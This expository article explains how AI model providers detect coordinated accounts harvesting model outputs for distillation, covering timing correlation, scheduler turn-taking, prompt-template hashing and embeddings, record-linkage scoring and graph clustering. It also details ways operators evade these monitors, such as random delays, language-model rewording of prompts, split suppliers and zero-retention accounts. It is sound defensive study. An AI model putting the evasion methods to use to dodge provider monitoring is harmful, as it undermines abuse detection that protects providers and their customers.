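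Aggregators that obscure user metadata, as described by NSA, CISA and FBI, can mislead a provider in two ways. An aggregator might make 500 customers look like one client by giving them all its own address, or it might hide that 500 accounts belong to one customer by removing the identifiers that link them. The provider can't tell from the missing data which has happened.

Anthropic attributed the February cases partly through IP addresses and request metadata, so some traces evidently survived. It didn't disclose whether those traces came through cloud platforms or only from accounts that connected to Anthropic directly.

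## Timing and volume

A reseller's server can replace a customer's address, handshake and headers, but the provider still records when each request arrives and when its response ends. Those times depend partly on the operator's software, so they may be related across accounts that share it.

An operator with thousands of accounts needs a scheduler, the part of a router that picks the account for each request. If the scheduler runs out of tasks or crashes, all its accounts stop sending requests at the same time, and they later resume together. They are active during the same hours even if their sign-up details place them in ten different countries. A scheduler that assigns requests to accounts in turn gives each account nearly the same number. When the provider bans one account, its share of the requests moves to the others or to a new account that starts at full load. Changing one setting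 can switch all the accounts to a new model, which would explain how MiniMax redirected so much traffic within 24 hours.

Anthropic called DeepSeek's traffic "synchronized" but didn't say how it measured this. Researchers have published several ways to do it.

### Comparing timetables

A simple method cuts time into windows, marks each account as active or idle in each one, and compares the accounts in pairs. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of windows in which both accounts were active divided by the number in which at least one was:

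J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose three accounts each send requests in eight hours of one day.

| Account | Hours with at least one request |
|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 |
| B | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 |
| C | 1, 2, 10, 14, 16, 20, 21, 23 |

A and B were both active in seven of the nine hours in which either was active, so their similarity is 0.78. A and C share three of 13 hours, so theirs is 0.23. Correlation, which is 1 for identical timetables and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.81 for A and B and 0.06 for A and C.

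Two accounts that each chose eight hours at random would share 2.7 on average, so the overlap between A and C is not evidence of a link. About one such pair in 5,700 would share seven or more. At that rate, a provider with ten million accounts would have about 1,750 unrelated accounts that matched A as well as B does, so the provider needs to see the match repeated over many days.

The calculation also treats every hour as equally likely. If A and B belong to two office workers in the same city, who each send requests in eight of the ten hours between 9:00 and 19:00, there is a 38% chance that they share at least seven hours. Providers therefore have to judge a match against the overlap usually found between honest customers, because comparing it with random timetables makes it look far too significant.

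### Lockstep behaviour on Facebook

Facebook used shared timing to find accounts that inflated the popularity of its Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n users and m Pages such that all n users Liked each Page within a set period. The period can fall at a different time for each Page, so an attacker can't avoid detection by waiting a month between Pages. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but the paper's example uses 20 users, five Pages and one week.

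Finding every such group would take too much computation, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes. It collects the users who Liked the same Page at about the same time and looks for other Pages that they also Liked together. It then uses those Pages to update the set of users, and repeats. Beutel and colleagues ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes. They investigated 22 randomly selected clusters and found Likes obtained by deceit in all of them, though a sample that small is consistent with a true rate as low as 87%. In 13 of the clusters, the Likes came from malicious browser extensions. Those accounts presumably belonged to real people, so the shared timing revealed who controlled the Likes without identifying the accounts' owners.

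*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in. SynchroTrap matches two users' actions if they involve the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The object can be a Page, an app, a followed account or the IP address the actions came from. SynchroTrap then calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair's actions over a longer period, such as a week, and links the pairs above a threshold. Users connected by a chain of links form a cluster.

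In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security team checked random samples and confirmed that between 99.0% and 100% of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the type of action. Other Facebook systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap detected.

These figures don't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. It discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid mistakes, so Zhipu's pool of 273 would barely have met the minimum. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object undetected, but with hourly windows over a week, that limit is a 50-digit number, too large to offer practical protection against a patient attacker.

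### AI accounts take turns

It's an odd coincidence if 20 strangers on Facebook Like the same five obscure Pages in the same weeks. An API request specifies only a model, which millions of people may use, so a shared target is weaker evidence of coordination. SynchroTrap could match requests by IP address instead, but residential proxies would make those matches less reliable. Volume also differs, since a Facebook account can Like a Page only once, while an API account may send thousands of similar requests.

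Someone who sells Likes needs many accounts to do the same thing, while a harvester usually needs each task answered only once, so its scheduler divides the tasks among the accounts. The accounts may all be active in the same hours, but from second to second they take turns sending requests.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this turn-taking. Suppose a harvesting program runs eight workers that share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the complete response, and then sends its next request through another account. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and the total barely changes, because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. With 40 independent customers, the total would vary much more. Khilar's measure is

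R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, N is the total for the group, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. R is about 1 for independent accounts, lower for accounts that take turns, and higher for accounts that are busy at the same moments. If the eight workers are each busy 80% of the time and pick accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

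The method works best when the provider already suspects some of the accounts. Khilar added simulated pools to real traffic from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models, and treated a fifth of each pool as known. The program then ranked the other accounts by how well their timing fitted that of the known ones. For four kinds of pool, 20 minutes of data were enough to rank a pool account above a random unrelated account 94% to 100% of the time. In laboratory tests, the figure was only 64% to 81% for pools that kept using one account until it hit a limit or timed out.

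In one of the four successful cases, a simulated honest company spread its work over several accounts, and the program recognised those accounts at least as well as it recognised the harvesters'. Timing can therefore show that accounts share software, but it can't show what the software is used for.

Khilar also found real accounts with nearly equal loads. In one hour of Chutes traffic, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If a scheduler had picked among them at random, their totals would have ranged from roughly 160 to 215, so strict rotation is a much better explanation. A group of 56 accounts showed the same pattern in another hour. Khilar doesn't claim that either group was abusive. Another 16 accounts sent exactly 273 requests each, every account to a different model, as a test comparing 16 models would produce.

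A provider can get stronger evidence by causing the change in activity itself. When it refuses a request because an account has reached its limit, some schedulers immediately switch to another account. In Khilar's tests of such schedulers, another account in the pool started a request within 0.3 seconds of the refusal far more often than chance would predict. Office hours can't explain this, because the refusal set the timing. A ban could provide similar evidence, although a replacement account may take longer to appear.

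Khilar tested a more deliberate version in which the provider delays the end of randomly chosen responses by 150 milliseconds. If another account's requests then start later after the delayed responses but not after the others, the two accounts probably share a worker. Random pauses in the client's software soon hid this effect.

### The volume signs in the US advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring three volume signs. The first is the subscription-to-usage ratio, which compares what an account consumes with what it pays. If someone on a $200 plan uses tokens that would cost $3,000 through the API, the ratio is 15. It tends to be high when a team shares one plan or a reseller has divided it among customers. The second is immediate maximum use by a new account. This is suspicious because most people take time to find uses for a new tool, while a replacement account in a pool can take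 on a full share of work in its first hour. The third is enterprise-scale throughput on a plan meant for one person, which suggests that a group or a program is using it. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* also lists round-the-clock use without the breaks a human would take.

According to Security Affairs, any of these signs alone might mean nothing, but the agencies expect the combination to be fairly reliable. The signs aren't independent, though. A programmer who switches from a rival service with coding agents already set up may reach the plan's limit on the first day, and if the agents also run overnight, this honest customer shows every sign.

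The volume signs describe single accounts, so they don't link accounts on their own. They can help if many accounts share an unusual profile, for example if 300 accounts reach maximum use within an hour of a mass ban. They help little against campaigns that make few requests from each account, such as Moonshot's relay, which averaged about six per account per day.

### Honest customers on the same schedule

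Many events cause unrelated customers to act at the same time. People in one time zone start work and break for lunch at similar hours. Programmers often schedule automatic jobs for midnight or exactly on the hour. During an outage every account goes quiet, and when service returns the customers' software retries all at once, much like a pool of accounts whose scheduler has restarted. A model launch can make thousands of customers switch to the new model on the same day.

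A provider can subtract the rise and fall of traffic across the whole service before it compares accounts, as Khilar's method does. But this doesn't remove the effects of events that affect only some customers, such as a fault at one cloud company.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found the same difficulty with the content of prompts. Homework deadlines and company scripts also produce groups of similar accounts, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Thresholds set on early weeks were meant to give false alarms in 1% of later weeks, but gave them in 12%. Khilar also tried to estimate chance by resampling individual accounts from past data, but this failed because it erased the coordination among honest accounts. Khilar therefore recommends setting thresholds from whole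 past weeks, which should be good advice for timing too.

Campaigns also differ from one another. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a program to distinguish state-backed campaigns on Twitter from honest communities such as members of the US Congress and academics. Its F1 score, which is 1 only if a program catches every case with no false positives, was 0.98 on new activity by campaigns it had already seen. The score was 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns and communities, mainly because of more false positives.

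Even an accurate timing test can produce mostly false accusations if many honest accounts share schedulers. Khilar calculates that if groups of these accounts outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9% of the groups found by a search of all traffic will be campaigns. Khilar recommends starting from accounts the provider already suspects of extraction, and not enforcing on timing alone.

### Accounts that send very little

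Timing evidence accumulates slowly when accounts send few requests. Suppose account A sends two requests a day, in different hours, and account B, which shares A's scheduler, is active in half of those hours. An unrelated account that also sends about two requests a day, at random times, has a one-in-12 chance of being active in any given hour.

| Days observed | Hours A shares with B | Average hours A shares with a stranger | Strangers who match A as well as B does, among ten million |
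|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | about 370,000 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.2 | about 560 |
| 14 | 14 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Two weeks are enough in this example only because the strangers' hours are random. If a million customers make their two daily requests within the same eight working hours as A, then after 14 days about 3,800 of them will match A as well as B does. The provider would need about seven weeks to reduce that number to 0.1. The accounts in OpenAI's July case averaged two suspicious prompts a day at the peak, which lasted only two days.

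A hundred known accounts show the scheduler's hours much more clearly than one does. Searching without any known accounts is harder, and the time needed grows with the number of accounts searched. Khilar's program missed the group of 56 when it searched an hour of traffic from all 3,069 active accounts, and found it only in a later search of 867 fairly busy ones. Each of the 56 accounts had completed about 170 requests in that hour. An account making two requests a day would take almost three months to make that many.

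In Khilar's simulations, random delays of up to 30 seconds failed to disguise strict rotation in a busy pool and reduced the operator's speed by 35% to 51%. But Khilar proves that some methods of assigning requests produce the same timestamps as independent customers, so no timing test can detect them. With few workers and tight limits on each account, the best of these methods kept 55% to 61% of the speed of rotation. The loss was smaller when the operator could run more workers at once.

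## Shared prompt templates

A harvester can give every account its own payment card, address and schedule, but it still has to send its tasks to the model as text. If a program writes the prompts, many will share wording, and the provider can search for that wording across accounts that have nothing else in common.

### Why harvesting programs repeat themselves

A program that collects a hundred thousand training examples usually takes tasks from a list and inserts each one into a fixed text. Part of that text tells the model how to format its response, because another program has to find the useful part and save it. Operators also tend to keep wording that works. The developer that tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning did this.

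The "expert data analyst" prompt that Anthropic published has the form of a template. A program could swap in another profession and leave the rest unchanged. Anthropic didn't say how the variations it saw differed from one another, so outsiders can't tell which detection method would have caught them.

Harvesters who relay real customers' requests don't need a template at first but may need one later. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi had Claude turn saved conversations into cleaner exchanges and judge the quality of responses. Another developer told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Each of these tasks suits a fixed instruction with a slot to fill, with a transcript in Xiaomi's case and perhaps the name of a language in the other.

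### Identical and nearly identical text

The comparison that takes the least computation uses the system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer's software sends ahead of each task. The provider removes incidental details, such as dates and extra spaces, and calculates a hash, a short code that is practically always different for different texts. It then counts how many accounts sent prompts with each hash.

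Matching prompt text can link accounts if the operator never changes the wording. Khilar writes that a fixed instruction linked Alibaba's accounts, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. Hashing the system prompts could have linked them if the prompts contained the instruction and the rest of the text didn't vary, since changing even one comma produces a completely different hash.

The provider can find near-copies by splitting each prompt into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and calculating the Jaccard similarity J between prompts, as it can for timetables. Here J is the number of sequences that two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

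The prompt "Solve this algebra problem and show every step of your reasoning" has 11 words, which form nine three-word sequences, from "solve this algebra" to "of your reasoning". Replacing "algebra" with "geometry" changes the three sequences that contain the word and leaves the other six unchanged. The two prompts share these six sequences out of 12 distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 6/12, or 0.5.

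| Prompt compared with the algebra prompt | Shared sequences | Different sequences in total | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve this geometry problem and show every step of your reasoning | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Show every step of your reasoning when you translate this letter | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Work through the following algebra question and explain how you reach each conclusion | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The letter prompt could easily come from an unrelated user who happens to use a stock phrase. The last prompt is a request for the same thing as the original, but it scores zero.

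Long slots can make J low even when two prompts share a template. Suppose two prompts have the same 60-word instruction followed by unrelated 3,000-word transcripts. They share 58 sequences out of 6,058, so J is about 0.01. A provider that already knows the template can instead measure the proportion of the template's sequences that appear in a prompt, which is 100% here.

### Searching millions of prompts

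A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in full. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages, shortens each comparison. The provider uses a hash function to give every word sequence a number, and keeps only the lowest number from each prompt. Each distinct sequence in the two prompts combined is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the prompts' lowest numbers match exactly when that sequence is in both. The chance of a match is therefore J, the fraction of the distinct sequences that the prompts share.

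Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each prompt a list of 128 numbers, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates J. When J is 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. The provider divides each list into 32 groups of four numbers, and compares two prompts only if all four numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

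1 − (1 − J⁴)³².

The algebra and geometry prompts would have an 87% chance of being compared, and the algebra and letter prompts a 19% chance. For two prompts with a J of 0.05, the chance is about one in 5,000. Missing 13% of pairs as similar as the algebra and geometry prompts hardly matters in a large campaign, because each account sends the template many times.

### Matching the meaning

Paraphrases need a comparison that doesn't depend on shared words. An embedding model turns a text into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors u and v is cosine similarity,

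cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A clustering program groups nearby vectors, and the provider checks which accounts the prompts in each group came from. The algebra paraphrase that scored zero would probably fall close to the original, but so would the questions of thousands of students with algebra homework.

Anthropic described an early use of this approach in December 2024. Its tool Clio uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by their embeddings, and uses Claude again to describe each group. That autumn, Anthropic had used it to find a network of automated accounts that wrote search engine spam with similar prompt structures. Anthropic removed the network because the coordination broke its rules, although no single conversation did. This one case doesn't establish how often Clio detects such networks. Anthropic also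 tested how well Clio recovered the topics of invented conversations, but that test didn't measure whether Clio links the right accounts.

The same difficulty appeared on a larger scale in 2026, when a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the system prompt looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing inside an exchange revealed the fraud.

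### A test on real chat traffic

In a study of query monitoring, Khilar measured how well a provider could find a campaign from prompt content alone. The study used WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 of the accounts active in a given week with simulated harvesters. The harvesters sent about 1,640 prompts in total, or about 33 each, which was normal for an account that week.

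The monitor combines the embeddings of an account's prompts into a profile of the subjects they cover. It compares this profile with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, then looks for a group of accounts whose profiles have moved away from that traffic together. One version gives more weight to accounts that have moved further. Another, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, uses only the direction in which each account has moved. Khilar developed both on earlier data, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks.

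| What the group of accounts sent | Weeks detected, weighted by distance | Weeks detected, by direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same problems, mixed half and half with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, with extra weight on maths | 0% | 4% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 0% | 0% |
| An honest benchmark, run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

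Both versions raised false alarms in just under 2% of cases without a campaign. On the earlier data, monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught the maths campaign in at most 1% of weeks. Comparing prompts across accounts therefore finds campaigns that per-account checks miss, at least when the prompts concentrate on one subject.

Even when a method detects a campaign, it can miss most of the accounts involved. When the distance-weighted version detected a campaign in the earlier data, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were harvesters, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the harvesters.

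The simulated campaigns were also much easier to find than real ones would be, because harvesters made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. When their share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. If a provider has ten million accounts, the 24,000 in Anthropic's February cases would be 0.24%.

The program works much better when some of a campaign's accounts are already known. When Khilar gave it 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. That result is optimistic, because the program also had the campaign's size and Khilar set its threshold with hindsight. But it suggests that prompt comparison is better for expanding a list of suspects than for searching a whole service for an unknown campaign.

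Another weakness is that the monitor learns what is normal from past traffic, which may already contain the campaign. When the simulated harvesters slowly increased their activity during the weeks used to set the threshold, the direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%.

Detection may also come after a harvester has gained most of the benefit. To measure that benefit, Khilar trained a small model on the maths prompts and their answers. The monitor checked weekly and typically raised its first alarm after the first week, when the harvester had already sent 1,640 prompts. Training on those prompts raised the model's score on a maths test by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 points for 3,000 prompts. A provider would have more time to interrupt a longer campaign.

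### Honest customers with the same prompts

The benchmark row in the table is the clearest evidence against treating similar prompts as proof of harvesting. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so two universities that test a model on the same benchmark send thousands of identical prompts. Khilar concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated shift in subject, whatever its purpose.

Accounts can also share prompt text because their users rely on the same software or tutorial. People who build AI agents often start from a published framework and keep its default instructions, and readers of a tutorial copy its example prompts. Coding tools add their own instructions to every request. Those instructions are distinctive enough that DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, checked incoming requests for certain strings to find customers who used Claude Code, OpenCode or similar tools. If two Anthropic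 accounts sent the same strings, that would show only that both customers used the same tool.

A provider can discount common text by counting the accounts that use it. Suppose it has ten million accounts, and 40,000 of them send a framework's default prompt. In the bits used earlier for browser fingerprints, sharing that prompt is worth

log₂(10,000,000 / 40,000) ≈ 8 bits,

while sharing a sentence that only 40 accounts use is worth about 18. But a rare prompt can still have many operators. If a small software company sells a contract-checking program to 40 law firms, and each firm connects it to its own account, the 40 accounts send the same unusual instructions and have nothing to do with one another. Searching public code for the wording wouldn't help, because the company has no reason to publish it.

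Some templates are stronger evidence that accounts are linked because few honest customers would use them. For example, a request to convert another model's saved reasoning into training examples also suggests that the accounts are being used for extraction. But operators can copy techniques from each other, which is one reason OpenAI couldn't treat all 15,000 users who matched its July extraction pattern as one operation.

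Relays set a stricter limit. Khilar considers a campaign whose prompts have exactly the same statistical pattern as those of some honest group. A test that catches the campaign with probability β must then also fire on the honest group with probability β. If such a group appears in a proportion π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a proportion α, then

β ≤ α / π.

If the tolerance is 1% and a similar honest group appears in one week out of ten, no test can catch the campaign in more than 10% of weeks. A company that forwards its own customers' requests may come close to this case, since real people wrote the prompts. Khilar didn't simulate such a relay, and real relays may differ from ordinary traffic, for example by forwarding only valuable requests or mixing several people's sessions in one account.

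### What survives rewriting

An operator can also have a language model reword every prompt before sending it. This defeats exact hashing and can reduce word overlap between prompts to almost nothing. Operators elsewhere already vary text to avoid similarity checks. For example, the dating-app studio gave parts of its code different names in more than 20 versions of its app, which Anthropic says was meant to stop app stores from linking the versions.

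The mix of tasks is harder to change, because it is what the harvester wants. Khilar's maths campaign supports this. Its prompts came from MetaMathQA, a dataset that researchers made partly by having a language model rephrase existing problems. The accounts therefore shared subjects more than sentences, but embeddings still revealed the group. Campaigns with a broad range of subjects were harder to detect. When the simulated accounts sent prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, the distance-weighted version caught them in only about 1% of weeks on the earlier data.

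Khilar also tried to disguise a campaign by having a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reword maths problems in the style of real WildChat users. Given one rewritten prompt and one real one, a classifier scored the rewritten one as more suspicious 97% to 98% of the time, and only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as real user prompts. When Khilar selected the most convincing rewrites and repeated them, the campaign escaped every detector, but it had only as much variety as about 151 different prompts. The small model trained on this campaign gained 4.4 points on the maths test, compared with 10.4 from the undisguised campaign.

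That is weak evidence that rewriting will stay expensive. A harvester with access to Claude or GPT can use a model that writes far better than one with 1.5 billion parameters. The classifier also learned to distinguish rewrites from users' prompts, not to tell whether two accounts' rewrites came from the same operator. If many honest people use AI tools to polish their prompts, such a classifier may mislabel them as harvesters.

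How much a harvester loses by disguising its prompts also depends on what its model can already do. In another of Khilar's tests, a model that already had the maths skill gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and nothing more from 900, apparently because it only had to learn the format of the answers. Natural-looking prompts worked as well as prompts from the dataset. Large AI companies start with capable models, so some of their campaigns may resemble this case.

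Requests for a particular output format should also remain when prompts are reworded. If a program can read only responses with the reasoning between certain tags, every prompt has to mention those tags, however the rest is worded. But an operator can ask for ordinary responses and have another model reformat them later. Operators may also have less need to make unusual requests for hidden reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that data easily available from current APIs can improve a model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning does, once the copying company trains its model further with reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that defences that judge queries in batches could be more effective than existing ones.

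The order of subjects is a plausible clue, but there is less evidence for it. If a program works through its list from algebra to chemistry to law, all its accounts may change subject at about the same time, even if their wording differs. Khilar's profiles add up a week of prompts, which discards their order. They also leave out vocabulary and writing style, which Khilar lists among the features still to test.

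### Privacy and retention

To find a template it doesn't already know, a provider has to compare the prompts of all its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Those prompts may contain medical questions, unpublished research or company code. Some were written by people who don't know the provider has them. Anthropic says the requests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of their users.

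Storing hashes instead of text reduces the exposure of customers' prompts, but anyone with access to the hashes can test a guess by hashing a suspected prompt and looking for a match. Khilar warns that pooling all users' queries into one statistic can also leak information, though less directly, and recommends that a person review the evidence before the provider acts. That review protects customers from mistaken bans but requires someone to read their prompts.

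Clio protects individuals when analysts study general trends. Claude leaves private details out of the summaries, and the tool drops groups with too few people. But to ban a spam network, the provider has to trace a group back to its accounts, so a tool used for enforcement can't keep the accounts anonymous throughout.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and responses after completing a request. The provider could still check each prompt against known templates while the model processes it, if the contract allows. But it can't later search past prompts for a newly discovered template, and whether it may keep even a hash depends on the contract. Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio's safety analysis.

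Zero-retention arrangements also attract people who want to avoid scrutiny. In the biology section of its September report, Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways researchers linked to hostile states get around its controls, and argues that safe access to the most sensitive capabilities requires some data retention. A harvester with a zero-retention account would be similarly protected from searches of past prompts, but the provider could still compare the account's billing records with those of other accounts.

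## Combining weak signals into clusters

A shared IP address block or a similar activity schedule is rarely enough to show that two accounts have the same operator. Several such matches together can be enough if the provider knows how often each one happens by chance. In the 1960s, statisticians worked out how to combine this kind of evidence to find records of the same person in different files.

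### Scoring a pair of accounts

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who worked for Canada's national statistics office, published the standard method in 1969. It compares two records field by field, for example by surname and year of birth, and needs two probabilities for each field. Applied to accounts, m is the chance that a signal matches between two accounts of one operator, and u is the chance that it matches between accounts of different operators. Each match multiplies the odds that the accounts belong together by m/u:

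odds after = odds before × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Suppose one operator controls 5,000 of a provider's one million accounts, and every other customer has one account. The accounts form about 500 billion pairs. The operator controls both accounts in about 12.5 million of these, so a randomly chosen pair has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of sharing an owner.

The provider checks whether both accounts connect from the same block of IP addresses. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.3 for two accounts run by the same operator (m) and 0.0001 for two unrelated accounts (u). These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. A match multiplies the odds that the accounts share an operator by 3,000, but this raises the probability only to about 7%, because the block matches for 3.75 million of the operator's pairs and for 50 million unrelated pairs.

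The provider then also compares client fingerprints (handshake and headers). If these match for half of the pairs run by the same operator (m = 0.5) and for 0.1% of unrelated pairs (u = 0.001), a match multiplies the odds by another 500, and the probability that the two accounts share an operator rises to about 97%. Of the pairs that match on both signals, 1.875 million belong to the operator and 50,000 are unrelated accounts.

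When two accounts differ on a signal, the provider multiplies the odds that they share an operator by (1 − m)/(1 − u), where m is the probability that two accounts run by the same operator match on that signal and u is the probability that two unrelated accounts do. This factor is 0.7 for the address block and 0.5 for the fingerprint, so a mismatch on both reduces the odds to about a third of their earlier value. Mismatches are only weak evidence against a link because one operator's accounts often differ from each other.

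Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Their method links pairs that score above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and sends the rest to a person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, explains that they proved this rule optimal, meaning that it leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any error rates the user will accept. But the user still has to choose those error rates. According to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), the choice of thresholds is subjective and based on manual review or on the quality of the links at different settings.

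### Where the probabilities come from

A provider can estimate u for one signal by comparing random pairs of accounts, because nearly all such pairs are unrelated. Estimating m is harder because the provider needs accounts that it knows share an operator, and most of those belong to operators it has already caught. These operators were probably more careless than average, so the estimate will tend to be too high for those it hasn't caught. If the true m for the address block were 0.03, the two matches would give a probability of 79% instead of 97%.

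Statisticians usually estimate m and u without any known matches, using the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with an estimate of which pairs belong together, calculates m and u from it, uses them to improve the estimate, and repeats. When only one pair in 40,000 belongs together, the algorithm may divide the pairs some other way, such as into pairs of colleagues and all other pairs.

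The starting odds matter just as much. If the provider had ten million accounts and the operator still had 5,000, only one pair in four million would belong to the operator. The same two matches would give a probability of about 27% that a pair did. The provider doesn't know the size of a campaign it hasn't found, so any precise probability for a pair of accounts depends partly on a guess.

### When the signals depend on each other

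Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent. Here, that means unrelated accounts that share an address block are no more likely than other unrelated accounts to share a client fingerprint. This often isn't true, for example when the accounts connect through the same company gateway or transfer station.

The next table keeps m and u the same and changes only how often unrelated accounts that share an address block also share a fingerprint.

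| Strangers with the same block who also share a fingerprint | Pairs of strangers that match in both | Probability that a matching pair has one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 50,000 | 97% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 79% |
| 5% | 2.5 million | 43% |
| 50% | 25 million | 7% |

In the bottom row, the fingerprint adds no information beyond the address block. A provider that measured the signals separately would get the same u for each signal in every row, so it would calculate 97% every time.

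Measuring how often unrelated accounts match on each whole combination of signals would capture the dependence between signals, but k signals that either match or don't have 2ᵏ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 signals. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) notes that such a full model typically can't be estimated, which is why independence is the common assumption. Log-linear models are a compromise, since they can include the dependence between chosen signals, such as address and handshake, and ignore other dependences.

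It is also hard to measure how often strangers match on a rare combination by chance. In the independent case, ten million random pairs would contain about one pair of strangers that matched in both respects, and about 37 pairs from the campaign. Most of the matching pairs would therefore come from the campaign, which makes them a poor sample for measuring coincidence. The provider could instead use customers it knows to be separate, such as businesses whose identity it has checked, but those businesses may use different networks and software from everyone else.

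### From pairs to clusters

Fellegi and Sunter's method evaluates each pair separately, even though the results depend on one another. If accounts A and B have the same operator, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. A provider that links A to B and B to C therefore can't consistently give A and C a 7% probability of sharing an operator. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) makes the same point about records and concludes that treating the comparisons as independent is, strictly speaking, untenable.

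Providers can cluster accounts by drawing a graph in which each account, card, phone number, device and address is a point, and a line joins each account to everything it has used. The simplest kind of cluster is the set of accounts in one connected component, which contains all the points that can be reached from one another along the lines. If accounts A and B share a card, B and C share a phone number, and C and D share a device, then all four form one cluster, even though A and D have nothing in common.

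Grouping linked accounts into components can find most of a campaign even when most pairs of its accounts don't match. In the example with one million accounts, only 15% of the operator's pairs match in both respects. If those matches are spread evenly, each of the 5,000 accounts still has about 750 links to the others, and all of them fall into one component. An operator can defeat this by using different suppliers, networks and software for each pool of accounts, so that the provider sees each pool as a separate cluster.

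Connected components also magnify errors. If 97% of links are correct, about 500 of the false links would join one of the operator's accounts to an honest customer, and some of those customers would be falsely linked to others. The component would contain the operator's 5,000 accounts and roughly 550 honest customers, so about 10% of its accounts would be wrong, compared with 3% of the links.

If chance links become a little more common, the method fails altogether. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that when random links average more than one per point, a single component contains a large share of the graph. An honest account averages 0.1 chance links in the independent case above and five in the 5% case. Links placed at random at that higher density would join about 99% of the provider's million customers into one cluster.

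In practice, chance links between accounts cluster around shared networks and popular software instead of falling at random. For the same average number of links per account, they spread less widely, but one popular value can still connect many unrelated accounts. Suppose 3,000 strangers use the same VPN server, and each also shares a card or an office network with three other accounts. Together they form a component of 12,000 accounts. If a single harvesting account uses that server once, those 12,000 join the operator's 5,000 accounts, and 71% of the resulting cluster are strangers.

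### Keeping strangers out

One remedy is to give common values less weight, as with common prompt text. Fellegi and Sunter estimated m and u from how often each value occurred, so two people with the same rare surname were a better match than two Smiths. A cruder version ignores any value shared by more than a set number of accounts, say 1,000. That suits addresses and client software but not payment cards, which strangers rarely share.

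A provider can also require two kinds of evidence with different causes before it links accounts. Two accounts may share an address and a handshake because they use the same gateway, but a shared payment card and a shared unusual prompt template are less likely to have a common innocent explanation. This requirement causes the provider to miss more links. In the worked example, 30% of the operator's pairs share an address block, but only half of those also share a fingerprint.

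The number of links an account has to the cluster also helps. In the example, each of the operator's accounts has about 750 links to the others, while almost no stranger is linked to more than one of them. A rule that admitted an account only if it was linked to at least two or three established members would exclude almost all the strangers and keep nearly all the operator's accounts.

Community detection generalizes this idea by looking for groups of accounts with many more links among them than would be expected if the same accounts were linked at random. If two offices each have 100 densely linked accounts and one employee has worked at both, grouping by connected components will merge the offices, but community detection will usually separate them. However, it may split one operator's accounts where the operator changed suppliers, and common versions can merge small groups in a very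 large graph. It also doesn't help when a gateway links unrelated users to one another, because they look exactly like a dense community.

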